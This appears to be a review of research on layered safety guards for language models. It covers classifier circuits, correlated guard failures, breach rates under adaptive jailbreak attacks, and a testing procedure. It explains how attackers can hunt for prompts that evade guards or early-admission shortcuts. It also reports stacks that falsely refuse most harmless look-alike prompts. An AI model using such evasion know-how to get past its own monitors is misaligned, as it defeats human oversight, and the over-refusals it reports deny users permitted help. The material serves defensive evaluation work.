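Suppose one classifier remains, and it is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless inputs. If the chance of harm is 30%, stopping means being wrong 30% of the time, while running the classifier lowers that to 10%. At a 5% chance of harm, running it is pointless, because even a flag would raise the chance only to 32% and the verdict would still be "harmless". This treats the two errors as equally bad. A developer who considers misses worse would have to change e(s), and the circuit would then run the classifier more often.

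The program needs an estimate of how each classifier is likely to answer, so the researchers trained a small neural network to predict this from the prompt's embedding, a numerical summary of its text. They tested the method on seven tasks, including judging agents' tool calls, applying physicians' rubrics and predicting which response people prefer. In the safety task, seven Gemma and Qwen models judged whether each response in BeaverTails, a collection of requests and responses, was unsafe. Across the tasks, the circuits were more accurate than any single classifier and than existing routers and cascades at nearly all budgets. On BeaverTails, the circuit queried the cheapest model on most prompts and kept the expensive ones for the highest budgets.

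#### Independence given the prompt

The method assumes that classifiers' answers are independent for a given prompt. To check this, Khalaf and colleagues ran eight classifiers 100 times each on 20 BeaverTails prompts. Within a prompt, correlations between classifiers' answers ranged from −0.10 to 0.15, and only one of the 20 prompts failed a test of joint independence, as expected by chance. Across prompts, the correlations reached 0.69.

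This condition is much weaker than conditional independence, which holds fixed only whether the input is harmful. Guards that always give the same answer to the same prompt satisfy the weaker condition automatically, even if they are all wrong about the same prompts.

#### What another classifier can add

Khalaf and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a new classifier can help. Let I be the information its answer gives about the true label, beyond what the prompt and the other classifiers' answers already give, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). Adding the classifier can lower the lowest achievable error, averaged over prompts, by at most √(I/2). If I is 0.0002, the error falls by at most one percentage point. Even an accurate classifier has an I of zero and adds nothing if it duplicates the others, the same problem indicated by a low effective number of votes. When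 classifiers were chosen by this measure, two or three were enough to match the full pool on the four tasks shown.

### Prompts on which no classifier is informative

More queries help only if the answers contain information. For a classifier that is right with probability a on a given prompt, one answer provides on average

(2a − 1) × log[a / (1 − a)].

Each answer provides an average of 1.76 nats of evidence if the classifier is 90% accurate and 0.0008 if it is 51% accurate, so the weaker classifier needs about 2,200 times as many answers to provide the same evidence. If a circuit can repeat queries without limit, its error on one prompt eventually falls exponentially with the compute it uses, at a rate set by the classifier that provides the most information per unit of compute.

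The average error over many prompts can fall much more slowly because, as Khalaf and colleagues show, a few prompts on which every classifier is close to guessing can dominate it. Suppose the share of prompts with an information rate below r shrinks in proportion to r^α as r approaches zero. If α is above 1, the average error still falls exponentially with average cost. If α is one half, the average error is only inversely proportional to average cost, so cutting the error tenfold takes ten times the average cost.

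In that analysis, nearly uninformative prompts turn up at random, but an attacker can search for them and send nothing else. The average over ordinary prompts is then a poor guide to the attacker's success. The attacker can also look for prompts that the guards usually get wrong, which the theory excludes by assuming that every classifier is right at least half the time on every prompt. If independent guards each call a certain harmful prompt harmless 80% of the time, a majority vote of 11 answers is wrong 98.8% of the time. Even without an attacker, Khalaf and colleagues found that extra queries tended to reinforce the error on prompts that most classifiers got wrong.

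A circuit may not make the extra queries. At one budget on BeaverTails, it made an average of 1.77 queries per prompt when its initial prediction disagreed with the classifiers' majority, but 0.95 when they agreed. It can also decide from the embedding alone, so a prompt that the embedding model confidently rates as harmless could pass without any guard checking it. The seven tasks used fixed data sets, so the results don't show how often an adaptive attacker could get a prompt through this way.

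Early admission is safe only if harmful inputs keep reaching the later stages as often as they did in testing. An operator can check the referral rate on harmless traffic, so the estimated savings and refusal rates are fairly dependable, but an adaptive attacker can change the referral rate for harmful prompts. Wald's test and the circuits also assume that a guard's answers stay as reliable as they were in testing, and this fails on prompts chosen to mislead the guard. Sequences that stop early only to block keep the any-flag rule's protection without either assumption, but they save almost no compute.

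## What measurements of stacked language model safeguards show

A developer can estimate what a stack of safeguards will let through by testing each one alone and combining the results, but checking that estimate requires attacking the whole stack. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues did both for seven safeguards in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (2026). The figures below come from the revised version, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which added repeated runs and better controls.

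### Seven safeguards and three questions

The safeguards protected Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model from 2023:

- a likelihood filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable
- a token-anomaly statistic, which flags prompts made of unusual tokens
- two probes, one on an early layer of the model and one on a middle layer
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which checks both prompt and response
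- a refusal-priming prompt, which makes the model readier to refuse
- a perturbation aggregator, which runs several altered copies of the prompt and sides with the majority, whether they refuse or comply

The last two change what the model generates instead of judging it, so they are not guards. The other five work under the any-flag rule.

An automated adaptive attacker tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. It attacked each safeguard separately, then the assembled stack, and also the model with no safeguard. The researchers ran everything three times, for 300 attempts per configuration. A separate language model graded the responses, and a harmful answer counted as a breach.

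The study asks three questions:

1. Do the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when the attacker works on one safeguard at a time?
2. Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt?
3. What gets past the assembled stack?

These sound alike, but none answers another. Suppose an attacker wants an answer to one harmful request and finds these prompts for it:

| Prompt | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
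| P, found by attacking A alone | Admits | Flags |
| Q, found by attacking B alone | Flags | Admits |
| R, found by attacking both together | Admits | Admits |

The request gets past each guard separately, so the answer to question 1 is yes. The guards never fail together on P and Q, so the answer to question 2 is no in a test that uses only those two prompts. R still gets past the whole stack. If no prompt like R existed, the stack would block the request, and the answers to questions 1 and 2 would be the same.

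### Separate attacks, and the same attack run twice

With no safeguard, 74% of attempts succeeded. The table shows how each safeguard performed alone. The third column comes from the test for question 2, and the last column includes refusals by the model itself.

| Safeguard | Attempts that succeeded | Blocked, out of 800 shared attack prompts | Matched harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
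| None | 74% | 0 | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 0 | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 7 | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 0 | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 30 | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 0 | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 0 | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 786 | 26% |

Excluding the guard model, the correlation between two safeguards' breaches ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When the attack was run twice against the undefended model, the correlation between the two runs' successes was similar, averaging 0.620 across three estimates. The highest pair of safeguards exceeded this average by only 0.026, while the three estimates differed by as much as 0.094. The correlations between safeguards are therefore not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because no pair could be distinguished from two runs of the same attack on the undefended model.

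The safeguards' failures are still correlated, at about 0.6, but the experiment can't show that the safeguards cause the correlation. Much of it comes from request difficulty. After Alotaibi and colleagues accounted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation among these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, the 71% reduction mentioned earlier.

The first version of the study reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 without the undefended comparison. Another, less obvious flaw in an earlier version was that attacks on different safeguards shared random numbers. Two safeguards that did nothing therefore faced identical attacks, and only grading noise could make their results differ.

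Pairs that include the guard model had correlations near zero, between 0.01 and 0.11. These low values aren't evidence of useful diversity, because the guard model blocked nearly everything and left too few breaches for a meaningful correlation. The method works best on weak safeguards, so it is less useful to developers who want to study strong ones.

### The same prompts for every safeguard

To answer question 2, the researchers ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts, made up of the 100 final prompts from each of the eight attacks (seven on safeguards and one on the bare model). Four of the seven safeguards let the model's own response through at least 770 times. The breaches of the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything, but a developer who saw only that number might conclude that they have the same blind spot. Alotaibi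 and colleagues therefore recommend always running the undefended model on the same prompts.

A safeguard can block most prompts and still add almost no protection. On Llama-2-7b-chat, an older model that refuses more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), but almost all of those would have failed without it. Its results therefore had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended run.

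### The assembled stack

The usual way to estimate a stack's failures is to count the requests on which every member failed when attacked alone. The next table compares this estimate with the results of direct attacks on six stacks.

| Stack | Best member alone | Estimate from the parts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
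| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

Without the guard model, the estimate was too optimistic every time. Six safeguards combined beat the best single one by 7 percentage points instead of the expected 17. None of the four pairs beat the better safeguard in it.

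Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap to safeguards interacting once assembled, but chance variation between attack runs could explain much of it. Two runs against the undefended model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62. By the joint-error formula, both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67% of requests. The estimate for two safeguards that do nothing would therefore be 67%, although an attacker would get through 74% of the time. The likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic come close to doing nothing, and their gap is about the same size. The estimate is too low whatever the cause, but the gap alone doesn't prove that safeguards interfere with one another.

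The full stack, including the guard model, had 7 breaches in 300 attempts and the guard model alone had 9, so the other six safeguards brought no improvement that the test could detect. On Llama-2, the full stack had no breaches in 300 attempts, but the guard model alone had only 4. The other six safeguards together were breached 6.3% of the time on Llama-2, compared with an estimate of 1.3%. Their best member alone was breached 5.3% of the time.

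### False refusals after assembly

JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject. The guard model alone refused 26 of these 100 harmless prompts. The full stack, which adds six safeguards, refused 83 and was not measurably safer.

Here too, the estimate from the individual safeguards was too optimistic. Tested alone, the safeguards refused 60 of the prompts between them, so the any-flag rate would be 60% if they only gave verdicts. The assembled stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Interaction between the safeguards is the natural explanation here, because the result doesn't depend on an attacker's luck. The refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator change what the model generates, and the probes then read the altered internal states.

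The 83% refusal rate wouldn't apply to ordinary traffic, because the matched prompts resemble harmful ones by design. The stack also refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection meant to provoke false refusals, whose prompts resemble harmful ones by design too. At the same threshold, the middle-layer probe flagged 1.8% of ordinary instructions but blocked 26% of the matched prompts. The comparison with the guard model is more useful than the absolute rate, since both received the same prompts.

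### What limits these results

The most important limit is that the guard model provided nearly all of the stack's protection, and its strength depended on the attack. A second automated attack got past the guard model in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the first, even though it tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. The stack's 2% figure comes from the first attack, which the guard model resisted well.

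The two protected models are small, date from 2023, and gave quite different results. On Llama-2, request difficulty explained 34% of the association, compared with 71% on the other model, and the attack succeeded so rarely that the correlations were too unstable to interpret. The stack refused every harmless prompt, but the undefended model also refused half of the matched prompts.

Grading added noise. When the grader judged the same response twice, its two verdicts on whether there was a breach differed 4.7% of the time. A human annotator reviewed 618 responses, most chosen because they were hard to grade automatically, and found 494 breaches, compared with 402 in the automated labels. The attack success rates may therefore be somewhat too low. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they could affect comparisons among the six weaker safeguards.

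### Current guards on a fixed refusal budget

Newer guards also have shared failures. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven guards with Gemma-4-31B, a much more recent model. Four, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, read the text, and three read the model's internal states. The test had no adaptive attacker. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three versions with the same intent and looked at the 344 that the model refused in one version but answered in another.

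The study set every threshold on 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts, which makes the arrangements easy to compare:

| Arrangement | Harmless prompts flagged | Requests let through, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single guard | 1% | 153 |
| Best any-flag pair | 1% in total | 153 |
| Best average of two guards' scores | 1% | 133 |
| All seven stacked | 1% in total | 184 |
| Best any-flag pair, each guard at 1% | 1.8% | 108 |
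| Best single guard with a lower threshold | 1.8% | 116 |

Adding a second guard at its usual threshold cut the leaks from 153 to 108, but mostly by flagging more prompts. The best single guard leaked 116 at the same false refusal rate as the pair. The remaining advantage of 8 requests is also inflated, because the pair was the best of 21 tested on the same requests. Seven guards did worse than one because they had to share the 1% budget.

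In 15 of the 21 pairs, the guards missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. At the 1% setting, every guard also caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. In the version the model answered most, the share was 1.1 to 6.4 times as large. Similarly, the Llama-2 probe mostly blocked attacks that would have failed anyway. Retraining one guard on differently worded versions of the same requests helped far more than stacking, raising the share of answered requests it caught from 24% to 89%.

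### Rules and language models as partners

A guard that works in a different way may be a better partner. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied guards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as run a command or change a database. One guard was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and four were language models acting as judges. On 560 actions that should have been blocked:

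| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers, n, by asking how many independent guards with the pair's typical miss rate would have the same joint miss rate:

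n = log(joint miss rate) / log(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the guards' miss rates. For the two judges, n is log(0.052) / log(0.105) = 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of a layer. When only outright blocks count as catches, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus a judge to 1.9 to 2.1. Using a second judge from another vendor gave a result in the same range as other pairs of judges, which is consistent with the weak effect of model family that Kohli found.

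A guard's accuracy alone poorly predicted how much it added to other guards. The rules caught 17 to 28 of the actions that a panel of three judges had missed, depending on the panel, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. An extra pack of rules lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any three-judge panel had missed.

The data were too few to show that rules and judges are independent, and on risky code collected by another team, the two were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in one collection they weren't written for, even though nobody was trying to evade them. An attacker who knows which patterns the rules match can avoid those patterns, so rules may help most against accidents and unsophisticated attacks.

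### The case for layering

Layering looks better against varied attacks that nobody designed for the stack. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) screened 19 published attacks and 15 defences, then tested combinations of defences against five representative attacks. Three prompt guards reduced attack success by 54%, 70% and 80% individually and by 94% together. If their effects had multiplied, about 2.8% of the original attack success would have remained, but 5.8% did. This comparison is rough because the figures are averages over different attacks, but the combination is clearly much better than the best single guard.

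In this test, the strongest prompt guard alone lowered a score for the quality of ordinary answers by 9.6%. All three guards together lowered it only slightly more, by 9.9%, probably because they blocked many of the same harmless prompts. Three recommended combinations, two of which also checked responses, reduced attack success by 85–100% on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The combinations refused 1.2–8.0% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look risky.

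These results are compatible with Karne's. Different guards recognize different attacks well, so several guards can catch more of a varied collection than one can, whereas Karne's requests shared a difficulty that affected all seven guards. Luo and Han also didn't hold false refusals constant, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of adding a guard from the benefit of flagging more prompts. They chose attacks based on how well they worked against undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defences.

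Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, similarly found that nearly every published attack they tried could be detected by at least one safety filter. This is encouraging, since many attack papers report success against a model with no filter. But the result depends on choosing the best filter for each attack afterwards. Getting the same coverage in practice would mean running all the filters, and their false refusals would add up.

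Stacked safeguards that block other attacks can still fail against one designed to target them. In *STACK* (2026), a pipeline of prompt and response guards cut attack success on a set of catastrophic requests to 0%, but an attack designed for the pipeline succeeded on 71%. A version of that attack developed without access to the pipeline succeeded on 33%.

Anthropic's production system is the best counterexample, because long testing by humans found only one serious vulnerability in it. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if one strategy got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No strategy got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. A layered system can therefore withstand sustained attack, but it's unclear how much the layering contributed, because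 the exchange classifier alone also had too few vulnerabilities to distinguish its rate from the full system's.

### How to test a guard ensemble under attack

These studies suggest a fairly simple procedure, though not a cheap one:

1. Run the attacks against the model with no guards, at least three times. This shows which requests are easy and how much the results vary by chance. On Llama-2, two runs gave a clear result that the third overturned.
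2. Give every guard the same attack prompts, along with the model's unguarded answers. A guard that blocks only prompts the model would have refused is adding little.
3. Assemble the system and set its thresholds on the service's own harmless traffic, so that the whole system stays within the permitted false refusal rate.
4. Have adaptive attackers work on the assembled system, using more than one kind of attack. Give them the same time and number of attempts against the best single guard, set to the same false refusal rate.
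5. Remove one guard at a time, reset the thresholds and repeat the attack.

The comparison most often missing from evaluations of stacked safeguards is with the best single guard. Without it, a developer can't tell whether a stack's good results come from combining guards or from one good guard.

Scoring rules and model versions can change a study's conclusions. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, and five findings reversed depending on whether referrals counted as catches or misses. For another judge, 50 of 112 batches went to a different model version from the one requested, usually with no warning. Developers should record which version produced each verdict and state what counts as a block. Wang and colleagues recommend also measuring added delay and memory use.

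Detecting small differences between good systems takes large tests. A system with a true breach rate of 1% still has about a 5% chance of showing no breaches in 300 independent attempts. Reliably telling a 2% breach rate from a 3% one takes about 3,800 attempts on each system. Repeated attempts at the same 100 requests give less information than the same number of independent attempts, so a larger test should include new requests as well as more runs.

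Measuring the breach rate this way doesn't require assuming that the guards are independent, because the test includes any errors they share. The measured rate applies to future attacks only if the attackers are no more capable than the testers and the model and guards stay the same. Neither condition holds for long in a public service, so the developer has to repeat the test as attacks improve and whenever the model or a guard changes.
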